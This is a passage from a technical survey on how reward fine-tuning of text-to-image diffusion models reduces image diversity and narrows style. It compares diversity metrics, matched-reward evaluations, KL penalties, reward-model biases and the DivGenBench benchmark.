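Albuquerque and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the most direct test. They first built image sets whose variety they controlled, such as eight roses in different colours and eight red flowers of different species. Raters saw two sets side by side and chose the more diverse one or rated them equally diverse.

| What raters were asked | Sets of four images | Sets of eight images |
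|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% correct | 26.7% correct |
| Which set is more diverse in a named attribute? | 82.5% correct | 53.3% correct |
| The same, after counting the attribute's values in each set | – | 77.9% correct |

The low figures in the first row show that "more diverse" is too vague a question to have one right answer, not that people are bad at seeing variety. The raters had not been told which attribute defined the correct answer, and someone who prefers eight species to eight colours has made a reasonable choice. The drop from four to eight images is a separate problem, which counting mostly fixed.

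The main study compared five generators on 86 pairs of concept and attribute, with sets of eight images and five raters per comparison. Agreement between raters was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). Albuquerque and colleagues found that, leaving out ties, the Vendi score picked the same set as the raters about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In about a quarter of the data, the raters' counts differed by more than four (seven colours against two, for example), and there the score matched the raters about 80% of the time.

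The choice of encoder made little difference overall. On the clear cases, encoders that used only the image did best, including the old Inception network. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that Inception ignores small differences and so detects near-identical images well. Prompting a combined image-and-text encoder with a question about the relevant attribute was not consistently better than prompting it with an unrelated question, where the Eiffel Tower is. No encoder was much better than chance at identifying sets that people found equally diverse.

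These results suggest that the scores are more reliable for comparing whole models than for judging single prompts. If errors were independent, a score that was right on 65% of prompts would pick the more diverse model over 99% of the time with 86 prompts. Albuquerque and colleagues ranked the five generators with three versions of the Vendi score, and none of the rankings reversed a significant difference in the human judgments. But errors are not independent if an encoder consistently fails to capture a feature, such as the colour of a bottle, and adding prompts won't correct that. The score should therefore be reliable for detecting severe collapse, but much less reliable for detecting a small loss of variety early in training.

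The attribute counters have weaker human validation than their precision suggests. Rassin and colleagues checked GRADE's answers on 1,000 individual images and found that 90.2% matched the majority of three human annotators, but nobody rated the variety of a set. Teotia and colleagues rely on earlier validation of their vision model and also had no one rate sets. The DeepMind data gives some indirect support, because raters' counts correlated at 0.88 with their final choices. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which takes both images and text, did better than the human raters on the controlled sets when asked to count a named attribute.

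*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested variety in faces in a smaller study. 25 people compared 22 pairs of group pictures and chose the one with less similar faces. Scores from a face-recognition encoder clearly separated the chosen pictures from the others. The study covered variety among faces in one picture rather than among images made from one prompt with different seeds, and the two generators compared probably differed a lot. But it suggests that a metric agrees better with people when it measures the specific attribute they are judging.

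### Why agreement on pairs is not enough

LPIPS and DreamSim were trained on human comparisons of images, such as which of two pictures looks more like a third. People were asked for comparisons because they find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. These comparisons determine only the order of the distances between images, but the average distance over a set also depends on how large those distances are.

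Suppose the three pairwise distances in one set of images are all 0.5, and those in another are 0.1, 0.65 and 0.65. The first set has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.47. Squaring every distance doesn't change which of two pairs is closer, but it gives the second set the higher average, 0.29 against 0.25. The original and squared distances therefore match human judgements about pairs equally well, but rank the two sets differently by variety.

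People also seem to judge a set by counting the different values they can see rather than by averaging distances. Raters in the DeepMind study mostly did this, and they ignored differences they found too small. One set of chairs was supposed to show eight materials, but all the raters counted only three or four. With averaging, each small difference adds a little to the score, and, as the square with four full corners shows, a few extremes can score higher than a wider range.

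What counts as similar also depends on the attribute. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgements on roughly 24,000 groups of three images. Annotators chose the odd one out for a named attribute, such as lighting or pose, and their choice could change with the attribute. A single distance has to combine these judgements with fixed weights, but someone looking at a whole set may weight them differently, for example by ignoring eight different backgrounds after noticing that every picture has the same face.

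Wang and colleagues used the judgements to train TPIPS, a similarity metric that takes the aspect as a text input. *T-DIG* (2026) computes the Vendi score from TPIPS similarities, which gives a separate effective number for each chosen aspect, such as lighting or pose. This removes the fixed weights, but someone still has to choose the aspects, and a collapse in any aspect left out would go unmeasured.

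## How much do the metrics change under reward fine-tuning?

Diversity usually falls as the proxy reward rises, so a model that has learned little tends to look more diverse than one that has learned a lot. For example, in an experiment by He and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained to count objects for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a KL penalty, to 56% with a penalty weight of β = 0.01, and to only 41% with β = 0.04. Measuring diversity at step 2,000 would compare a model that had gained 49 percentage points with one that had gained 13. To measure how much a training method reduces diversity, researchers need to compare models at matched reward, meaning at checkpoints with the same proxy reward.

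Models with the same mean reward can differ greatly in variety. In the earlier example with four teapot styles, the distribution at β = 0.1 has a mean reward of 0.249 and 2.58 effective styles. A model that drew the best style 83% of the time and the worst style 17% of the time would have the same mean reward but only 1.58 effective styles.

### Ways to match

Passaro and colleagues set a threshold, such as a GenEval score of 0.95, test each run every 10 training steps, and evaluate the first checkpoint that reaches the threshold. A setting counts as successful only if all three of its runs, each with a different random seed, reach it. One setting's runs took 160, 100 and 210 steps, so comparing runs after a fixed number of steps would not have matched their scores, even within the same method.

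*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the LAION aesthetic score was close to 6.0. The base model scored 5.51, and the trained models ended between 5.96 and 6.07. That 0.11 spread is nearly a quarter of the typical gain, so the trained models' scores are only approximately matched.

One can also fix diversity and compare rewards. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) does this in one comparison, which measures how well images match their prompts at an Inception Score of about 1.28. The Inception Score has a minimum of 1 and is high when a classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many classes. In an experiment on furniture layouts, the paper matches the reward instead. Its main image results match neither reward nor diversity. They use each method's best operating point, the checkpoint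 closest to an ideal combination of the two. Which checkpoint is closest depends on how one scales the two axes.

Comparing models at the same proxy reward does not control for image quality, because one of two models with equal GenEval scores may produce much uglier images. It also does not make the base model a fair comparison, because some of the drop in diversity after fine-tuning comes from producing fewer incorrect images.

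### Existing methods at the same GenEval score

Passaro and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They tested Flow-GRPO and RSM, which both treat denoising as a chain of decisions, and three faster methods, AWM, DiffusionNFT and RAM. These three score images generated by the model, then train the model on them with a version of the ordinary flow-matching loss in which each image's reward determines its influence.

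In the table, diversity is the average DreamSim cosine distance between images for the same prompt, using DreamSim's OpenCLIP-based component. Drift is the per-prompt Fréchet distance from the base model. The drift columns use GenEval prompts, and DrawBench provides prompts of other kinds. For RAM, β is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Model | GenEval score | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Diversity, DrawBench | Drift, Inception | Drift, DINOv2 |
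|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.302 | 0.274 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.184 | 0.214 | 113 | 1,030 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 0.95 | 0.170 | 0.208 | 117 | 1,078 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.163 | 0.193 | 133 | 1,211 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.155 | 0.189 | 114 | 1,019 |
| RSM | 0.94 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 133 | 1,271 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 144 | 1,352 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.94 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 145 | 1,468 |
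| AWM | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.132 | 159 | 1,412 |

Every trained model lost at least 39% of the base model's diversity on GenEval prompts, and AWM lost 69%. Put differently, the average cosine similarity between two images for the same prompt rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for RAM with β = 3, and to 0.91 for AWM. The losses hardly depend on which part of DreamSim is used. With the DINO-based part, Flow-GRPO lost 45% instead of 49%, and AWM again lost 69%.

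With the distribution-based reward term that Passaro and colleagues propose, RAM reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with a diversity of 0.200. At least 31% of the diversity that Flow-GRPO lost, and about half of what AWM lost, was therefore unnecessary for reaching that score.

Small differences between rows mean little, because every method except RAM has only a single checkpoint. The RAM figures are averages over three runs. At β = 1, the standard deviation between those runs was 0.021, so RAM's lead of 0.008 over Flow-GRPO could easily be chance. The gap of 0.068 between RAM and AWM at the same setting is more than three times that standard deviation.

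Drift usually rises as diversity falls, but not always. RSM and RAM with β = 1 have the same drift on Inception features, although RSM is less diverse. On DINOv2 features, the DiffusionNFT model trained on several rewards drifted furthest, although AWM produced the least diverse images. This fits the earlier finding that drift reflects both a change in how the images look and a loss of diversity.

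Training speed doesn't explain the ranking, since RAM trains faster than AWM and DiffusionNFT but kept more variety than either. According to figures from the papers that introduced the methods, AWM trains about 8 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT 24 times and RAM 52 times.

### Several rewards at once

Training on several rewards does not necessarily preserve diversity, even though a picture that exploits one reward may score badly on another. The multi-reward DiffusionNFT model, trained on PickScore and related preference rewards as well as GenEval, was no more diverse than the version trained on GenEval alone, and on DrawBench it was clearly less diverse (0.106 against 0.143). Passaro and colleagues sampled the multi-reward model at a guidance strength of 1.0, as its developers prescribe, and the other models at 4.5. Weaker guidance normally gives more variety, so this difference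 is unlikely to explain the low figure.

The theory of the optimum leads one to expect this result, because a weighted sum of per-image scores is itself a per-image score.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, are more positive about combining rewards. When they trained on GenEval alone, the model often drew the right objects with almost no background. Adding HPS, a preference reward, gave richer scenes and more natural compositions. They found that this delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and they recommend stopping training early.

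These results are compatible, because Liang and colleagues describe what each picture contains, while Passaro and colleagues measure how much pictures differ.

### A reward for text rendering

Diversity fell mostly on prompts that asked for text when Passaro and colleagues trained on text rendering, with a threshold of 0.96. RAM with β = 2 halved diversity on these prompts, from 0.258 to 0.128, but reduced it only from 0.274 to 0.245 on DrawBench's general prompts. With β = 5, diversity was 0.192 on the text prompts and 0.252 on DrawBench. Both prompt sets were needed to show how large the loss was and how far it spread.

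The size of the drop also depended on the encoder. On text prompts, the OpenCLIP-based part of DreamSim fell by 50% at β = 2, but the DINO-based part fell by only 19%, possibly because encoders trained on captions respond to words in a picture. The base model often misspells a sign, in a different way each time. Once the model spells the sign correctly every time, the images contain the same words, and a caption-trained encoder may place them closer together even if the shops and streets around the sign still vary. If so, part of the larger drop is due to the model learning to spell correctly, which is what the task requires.

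### When held-out rewards fall

He et al. trained the same base model with GRPO and tracked diversity and several held-out rewards. Their diversity score is the average cosine distance between image embeddings, evidently multiplied by 100. In some runs, they omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Training | Steps | Proxy reward, before → after | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
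|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 9.70 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no KL | 2,000 | 0.63 → 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, no KL, no division | 2,000 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 28.5 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, β = 0.01, no division | 2,000 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
| Text, no KL | 600 | 0.58 → 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 18.15 |
| Text, no KL, no division | 600 | 0.58 → 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.68 | 28.0 | 19.37 |
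| Text, β = 0.01, no division | 600 | 0.58 → 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 21.32 |

Training on GenEval without a penalty reduced diversity by 29% and HPSv3, a learned preference score, by 31%. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples along edges. This damage lowers HPSv3 but not the GenEval score, which relies on an object detector. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose slightly in the same run, so held-out scores that respond to different properties can move in opposite directions.

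The change also depends on the test prompts. When Passaro and colleagues scored the AWM model with ImageReward, the average rose from 0.84 to 1.03 on GenEval prompts but fell from 0.86 to 0.57 on DrawBench. ImageReward depends on both how well the image matches the prompt and the quality of the image. On prompts like those used in training, the better match probably outweighed any loss of quality, while on other prompts the match improved less and so offset less of the loss.

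Flow-GRPO's released GenEval model scored higher than the base model on both sets, at 1.22 and 1.01. Held-out scores are also likely to rise if the proxy is a preference model, as in the earlier PickScore run by Liu and colleagues. The direction of change in a held-out reward thus depends mainly on whether gains in prompt matching and appearance exceed the damage. It is a weak indicator of repetition, because Flow-GRPO lost about half of its diversity and AWM more than two thirds even though ImageReward on GenEval prompts rose for both.

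### Does a KL penalty help at equal reward?

Liang and colleagues report that a KL penalty mainly slows training. Their runs with and without a penalty showed "qualitatively similar hacking behavior" when they reached comparable rewards. Models trained with preference rewards settled on recurring styles, colours and visual templates, while those trained with rule-based rewards tended to omit backgrounds and repeat structures. Liang and colleagues judged this by looking at images and give no diversity figures for it.

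The measured comparisons show that the penalty prevents some loss of diversity, but the amount varies widely. The first row below is from Yan and colleagues, who used LPIPS, and the other two are from Passaro and colleagues, who used DreamSim. The last column gives the share of the diversity loss that the penalty, or the stronger penalty, prevented.

| Training reward | Matched at | Base model | No or weaker penalty | Stronger penalty | Loss prevented |
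|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | about 6.0 | 0.646 | 0.601 (DDPO) | 0.643 (DPOK) | 93% |
| Text rendering | 0.96 | 0.258 | 0.128 (RAM, β = 2) | 0.192 (RAM, β = 5) | 49% |
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.302 | 0.163 (RAM, β = 1) | 0.184 (RAM, β = 3) | 15% |

The aesthetic comparison probably overstates the effect. DPOK is a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, but according to Neupane and colleagues, it also formulates denoising differently from DDPO. It also stopped at a slightly lower aesthetic score, 5.96 against 6.00. DPOK kept more variety, but its ImageReward was lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.90 for DDPO and 0.92 for the base model.

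The GenEval comparison is close to what Liang and colleagues describe. Raising β from 1 to 3 restored 0.021 of the 0.139 lost, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs at β = 1. A viewer could fairly call the two models' pictures similar. The difference was much larger for text rendering, so the conclusion that a penalty only changes the speed of training doesn't hold for every reward.

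The results from He and colleagues look like the strongest evidence for a penalty. Diversity in the penalised run stayed at 21.73, almost the base model's level, though the run had reached a GenEval score of only 0.81. In the unpenalised run without division, diversity would have been about 18.4 at that score if it had fallen in proportion to the gain in reward. This estimate favours the penalty, but diversity would have to be measured at that score to confirm it.

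The penalised objective J gives a reason to expect some benefit. Let p* be the optimum for a given β, and let q be any other distribution with the same expected reward. Since p* is optimal, J(p*) ≥ J(q). The reward terms are equal and cancel, which leaves

KL(p* ‖ p_base) ≤ KL(q ‖ p_base).

At its optimum, a penalised model therefore has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any model with the same reward. In the teapot example, the base model draws all four styles equally often, so the smallest divergence also means the largest effective number of styles. This is why the tilted distribution has a larger effective number of styles (2.58) than the alternative with the same reward (1.58).

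The inequality doesn't guarantee a large difference. An unpenalised run that stops early might move almost as little as a penalised one. That would agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping in language models. Real training may also miss the optimum.

A stronger penalty also stops helping at some point. With β = 4, RAM's GenEval score peaked between steps 170 and 240 in every run and then declined, without meeting the threshold of 0.95. On text rendering, a strong penalty capped the reward instead, at 0.950 with β = 8 and 0.923 with β = 12. Drift on text rendering varied four to six times as much between runs at β = 2 as at β = 4 or 5, so a single run with a weak penalty is poor evidence of how much variety a method usually loses.

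### Diversity along the training curve

*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) tracked diversity, measured by the average cosine distance between DINOv3 embeddings, as DiffusionNFT was trained on PickScore, GenEval and text rendering. With each reward, diversity fell as the proxy score rose, so the loss began before the final checkpoint.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse in diversity partly to the choice of training images. DiffusionNFT, AWM and RAM train on images the current model has just generated, so a composition that has become rare seldom appears among them and receives little direct training. In a toy version with nine clusters of points, only the two clusters at the ends had a high reward. The base model covered both, but after training with DiffusionNFT, most samples fell in one of them. This is further evidence that collapse can occur even among equally good outcomes.

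In RefMix, the proposed remedy, the base model performs roughly the first tenth of the denoising steps for 18 of the 24 training images in each group. The current model then performs the remaining steps. The early steps largely determine composition, so the training images include layouts that the current model would rarely produce. RefMix splits the steps between the two models in the same way when it generates images after training.

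At the end of training on GenEval, RefMix raised RAM's diversity from 0.059 to 0.101 and its reward from 0.822 to 0.837. For AWM, diversity rose more, from 0.049 to 0.132, but the reward fell from 0.815 to 0.799. When AWM was trained on text rendering, the two diversity metrics moved in opposite directions at almost the same reward. DINO distance rose from 0.157 to 0.167, while LPIPS fell from 0.548 to 0.484. DINO distance reflects shape and layout more than fine texture, so the layouts may have become more varied and local detail less varied.

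To match rewards more closely, Kim and colleagues varied the share of denoising steps that the base model performs at generation time, from none to 25%. A larger share generally gives more diversity and less reward, so each trained model produces a curve of diversity against reward. They interpolated to find the RefMix model's diversity at the ordinary model's reward. With DiffusionNFT, RefMix gave 12% more diversity for PickScore, 44% more for GenEval and 40% more for text rendering.

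Those gains depend on the base model's help at generation time. In a separate test, the trained DiffusionNFT models made their pictures alone.

| Training reward | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, RefMix | Diversity, ordinary training | Diversity, RefMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.41 | 22.42 | 0.093 | 0.085 |
| GenEval | 0.718 | 0.769 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| Text rendering | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.102 | 0.069 |

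On their own, the RefMix models were less varied with all three rewards. The higher reward may explain some of this for GenEval, but for PickScore the rewards are almost identical. RefMix therefore seems to train a model to make better use of varied beginnings without making the model itself more varied. A diversity figure for such a method describes the whole sampling procedure, so attributing it to the trained network alone would be misleading.

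A model could also score well on an average over all images even if only its poor images still varied. Kim and colleagues check this with a second score that weights each image in proportion to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, so images with higher rewards count more. They choose τ for each prompt so that, where possible, the weighted set has an effective size of a quarter of the original number of images. With ordinary DiffusionNFT training on PickScore, this score was 0.078, compared with 0.084 for the plain average, so the remaining variety was not confined to poor images.

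### Runs that kept their variety

Reward fine-tuning often reduces diversity substantially, but not always. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, B²-DiffuRL reached an aesthetic score of 6.03 with an LPIPS diversity of 0.647, almost the same as the base model's 0.646. Two other methods fell to 0.548 and 0.517 at similar aesthetic scores, so the modest aesthetic score alone doesn't explain why B²-DiffuRL preserved diversity. It may disturb composition less because it concentrates training on the later denoising steps, which mostly add detail.

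B²-DiffuRL did worse than the base model on another metric, Inception Score (26.2 against 30.3). That score depends on both the variety of the images and how confidently a classifier recognises each one, so the drop need not mean a loss of variety. Even so, it means the unchanged LPIPS value isn't enough to show that nothing was lost.

Neupane and colleagues measured a small increase in Inception Score on one task. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw scenes such as railway tracks in correct perspective, with a reward for lines that meet at a vanishing point. Their method, iADD, drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. It raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.78 and the Inception Score from 1.274 to 1.288. With DDPO and B²-DiffuRL, the Inception Score fell to 1.260 and 1.255.

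These differences are too small to support a strong conclusion, especially since the Inception Score may rise only because the objects are clearer. In another of their tests, BranchGRPO had a higher Inception Score than DanceGRPO (1.292 against 1.275) but a lower LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt (0.745 against 0.762), so which of these two GRPO variants kept more variety depends on the metric. The increase on the perspective task is better read as a sign that variety did not measurably collapse than as a sign that it grew.

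### Reading the measurements together

Looking at the proxy reward, a held-out reward, diversity and drift together narrows down what may have happened. Training can only raise drift, and drift values are comparable only within the same study. The drift figures below are Fréchet distances on Inception features. In the two aesthetic-score cases, the base model's entry is blank, which suggests it was the reference. The examples were described earlier and are shown here with the relevant figures.

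| Proxy | Held-out reward | Diversity | Drift | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Down | Up | RAM on text, β = 2: ImageReward 1.00 → 0.55, DreamSim 0.258 → 0.128, drift 219 | The images have become worse as well as more alike. A per-image score is enough to show the damage. |
| Up | Up | Down | Up | Flow-GRPO on GenEval: ImageReward 0.84 → 1.22, DreamSim 0.302 → 0.155, drift 114 | The pictures score well but repeat. Only a metric for sets of images shows the loss. |
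| Up | Down | Flat | Up | DPOK on aesthetic score: ImageReward 0.92 → 0.79, LPIPS 0.646 → 0.643, drift 63 | The images changed, perhaps matching their prompts less well, without becoming much more alike. Noise could also be propping up LPIPS. |
| Up | Up | Flat | Up | B²-DiffuRL on aesthetic score: ImageReward 0.92 → 0.97, LPIPS 0.646 → 0.647, drift 53 | Training probably cost little variety within prompts. A second diversity metric should confirm it. |
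| Up, but less than in other runs | Up | Flat | Not reported | GRPO on GenEval, β = 0.01: HPSv3 9.70 → 10.17, diversity 21.84 → 21.73 | The penalty may have preserved variety, or training may not have gone far enough to lose it. A comparison at equal reward would distinguish the two. |

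## How can a narrowing of style be measured?

Fine-tuning can narrow a model's style without reducing the diversity of images within each prompt. Suppose the base model draws "a dog" as a photograph and "a castle" as a watercolour, and the fine-tuned model draws both as glossy digital paintings. The two prompts no longer differ in style, but the dogs can still differ from one another as much as before, and so can the castles.

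A measurement over all prompts includes that difference, but differences between objects may hide it. Encoders trained to classify or caption images probably give more weight to a picture's content than to its style. In an invented example, the variance of the embeddings is the sum of a content part and a style part. In the base model, content contributes 0.60 between prompts and 0.20 within them, while style contributes 0.08 between prompts and 0.02 within them. Fine-tuning cuts the style variance between prompts to 0.01 and changes nothing else.

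| Variance measured | Base model | After narrowing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within prompts, content and style | 0.22 | 0.22 | none |
| Over all images, content and style | 0.90 | 0.83 | −8% |
| Within prompts, style only | 0.02 | 0.02 | none |
| Over all images, style only | 0.10 | 0.03 | −70% |

A useful measure of narrowing style must compare images across prompts and respond mainly to style. Even a perfect style encoder would fail to detect the narrowing if it were used to compare only images generated from the same prompt.

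### The "AI look"

Users and developers often call the shared style of generated images the "AI look". *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of technical notes, lists overly smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, bland compositions, and oversaturated or uniformly bright colours. According to the notes, common scorers such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2 favour female portraits, soft focus and high brightness.

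Krea, which makes image-generation tools, has released models meant to avoid this look. It developed one of them with Black Forest Labs (BFL), the maker of the FLUX generators, and BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents it as a fix for the oversaturated "AI look". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many generators have converged on "a narrow set of default aesthetics" while the field optimised for reliability. Both companies are promoting a product, so these statements are better evidence that developers recognise the problem than of its size.

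A narrow style can have causes other than reward fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues object to filtering training data with aesthetic scorers because the scorers may discard images with deliberate motion blur as defective. They also found that even a small share of AI-generated images in the training data biases a model's output. In their model, high saturation and texture problems were common in early checkpoints, before any training on preferences or rewards. Liang and colleagues note that strong guidance can also saturate colours. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model at the same guidance strength, as with diversity scores, separates these causes from the effect of the reward.

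### How rewards favour one look

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute style narrowing to biases in the reward model. They focus on HPS v2.1, which scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Training on it tends to produce smooth, glossy or overexposed pictures. In their example, the generator was given a prompt for a minimalist picture and returned an oily, heavily rendered one. A person gave the picture a low score, but HPS v2.1 gave it a high one. The HPS v2.1 score fell when the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt text used for scoring.

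This example illustrates the bias but doesn't prove it. Adding "realistic" might also lower the score of a correct minimalist drawing. A stronger test is to compare the scores of a picture that follows the prompt and a more polished one that doesn't.

In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that people usually avoid, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Several generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite. Reward models then scored both images against the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with human ratings, decided which image fitted better.

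HPSv3 gave the higher score to the image that better fit the caption in only 38% of pairs, HPS v2.1 in 57%, ImageReward in 76% and PickScore in 85%. BLIP and CLIP, two encoders that match images with text and were not trained on preferences, did so in 97% and 91%. Models of this kind can therefore handle the captions, so the preference training is the likely source of the errors.

The way developers collect preferences may explain part of this. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), a blog post on Krea's model, gives the example of one user who loves fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. A model can learn either taste, but a model trained on a mixture of their choices suits neither user. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's training data kept only pairs on which the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, which leaves out most comparisons where tastes differ.

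Preference models show a similar bias toward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces, producing 16,000 images. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of five preference models, including HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52), but not for ImageReward (0.30). CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor did not show this pattern. The bias probably comes from people, because the 47 participants in a related study tended to rank attractive faces higher even when comparing two real photographs and asked to judge only image quality.

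Mannering and colleagues then optimised images for HPS v2.1 from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise and leaves its weights alone. For one generator, the HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the images moved away from the prompt. Their average attractiveness, as predicted by a classifier, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1 also made faces more attractive, younger and more often female. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which also used ReNO, reports that optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned images of diverse people into images of White people.

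The resulting style depends on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro separately on HPS, on an object detector, and on a multimodal model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and the matching model led to simple scenes with the object in the centre. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours were still too saturated.

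These descriptions come from looking at sample images, and Hong and colleagues did not measure colour or style diversity. But their scores fit the descriptions. Training on the detector lowered the aesthetic and preference scores, and training on HPS lowered the scores for matching the prompt. Hong and colleagues saw similar trends with a version of Janus-Pro about seven times as large.

All the rewards also led to distorted or duplicated objects. In 202 pairs of images with and without such faults, HPS scored the clean image higher only 53% of the time. Images can therefore share a polished look but have different defects, and these differences may raise a general diversity score.

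### DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues built the benchmark DivGenBench to measure this kind of narrowing. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties. Each prompt combines a template with words for particular attributes, and each property has its own score.

| Property | Example of a prompt | Score | Formula | More varied when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A portrait of an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows | Identity Divergence Score | mean cosine similarity over all pairs of faces | lower |
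| Style | A fire hydrant painted in the style of Rococo | Artistic Style Coverage | reach of the generated images ÷ reach of real paintings | higher |
| Layout | Three boats on a clean white background | Spatial Dispersion Index | 1 − mean layout similarity | higher |
| Tone | Ten children on a couch, dimly lit | Photographic Variance Score | sd(saturation) + sd(brightness) + sd(contrast) | higher |

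The Identity Divergence Score uses embeddings from ArcFace, a face-recognition network. It equals 1 minus the mean cosine distance used for pairwise diversity, so a higher score means the faces are more alike, despite the name. "Face similarity" is a clearer name for it.

The prompts for the style score combine everyday subjects with 27 art styles. The score is the Image Retrieval Score, described earlier, computed using CSD, an encoder designed to compare images by style. It estimates how many different reference paintings the generated images could retrieve, relative to the number that real paintings from outside the reference set could retrieve. If the real paintings would eventually retrieve 5,000, a score of 0.179 means the generated images would retrieve about 900.

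The score counts paintings rather than styles, so a model that produced one typical picture for each of the 27 styles would retrieve at most 27 paintings, however often it repeated those pictures. A low score could therefore mean either that styles have disappeared or that each style has become more uniform.

**Layout** dispersion is the only one of the four scores that compares images for the same prompt. A detector draws a box around each object, and an algorithm matches the boxes in two images so that they overlap as much as possible. The overlap of two boxes is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. Layout similarity is the sum of these overlaps divided by the number of objects in the image with more of them. Suppose two pictures each show two boats, and the matched boxes overlap by 0.6 and 0.4. The similarity is 1.0/2 = 0.5, so the dispersion (1 minus the similarity)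 is also 0.5. If the second picture has an extra boat by mistake, the similarity falls to 1.0/3 and the dispersion rises to 0.67, so drawing the wrong number of objects can increase the measured variety.

To measure tone, the benchmark calculates each image's average saturation, average brightness and contrast (the standard deviation of its grey values). The score adds up how much each of these varies from image to image. For example, if half the prompts ask for dark pictures and half for bright ones, and the base model's pictures have an average brightness of 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second, the standard deviation of brightness across images is 0.3. If fine-tuning raises the dark pictures to 0.6, that standard deviation falls to 0.1.

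The tonal score depends only on spread, so it would not change if every picture became brighter by the same amount. Overexposure is one of the symptoms that Chen and colleagues describe, so the averages need to be reported alongside the score.

### Results on FLUX

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 Dev on HPS v2.1, with and without CLIPScore as a second reward. They compared their own method, D²-Align, with the existing methods Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO.

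| Model | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.315 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| *Trained on HPS v2.1* | | | | | | | |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 1.664 | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 1.703 | 0.283 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 1.533 | 0.302 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
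| D²-Align | 0.343 | 1.771 | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| *Trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIPScore* | | | | | | | |
| DanceGRPO | 0.333 | 1.520 | 0.286 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.343 | 1.744 | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.310 | 1.616 | 0.309 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align | 0.314 | 1.762 | 0.328 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

With HPS v2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised that proxy from 0.310 to 0.367. ImageReward, a held-out reward, also rose slightly, but style coverage fell by 75% and tonal spread by 59%. Anyone who checked only the two rewards would have concluded that the model had improved.

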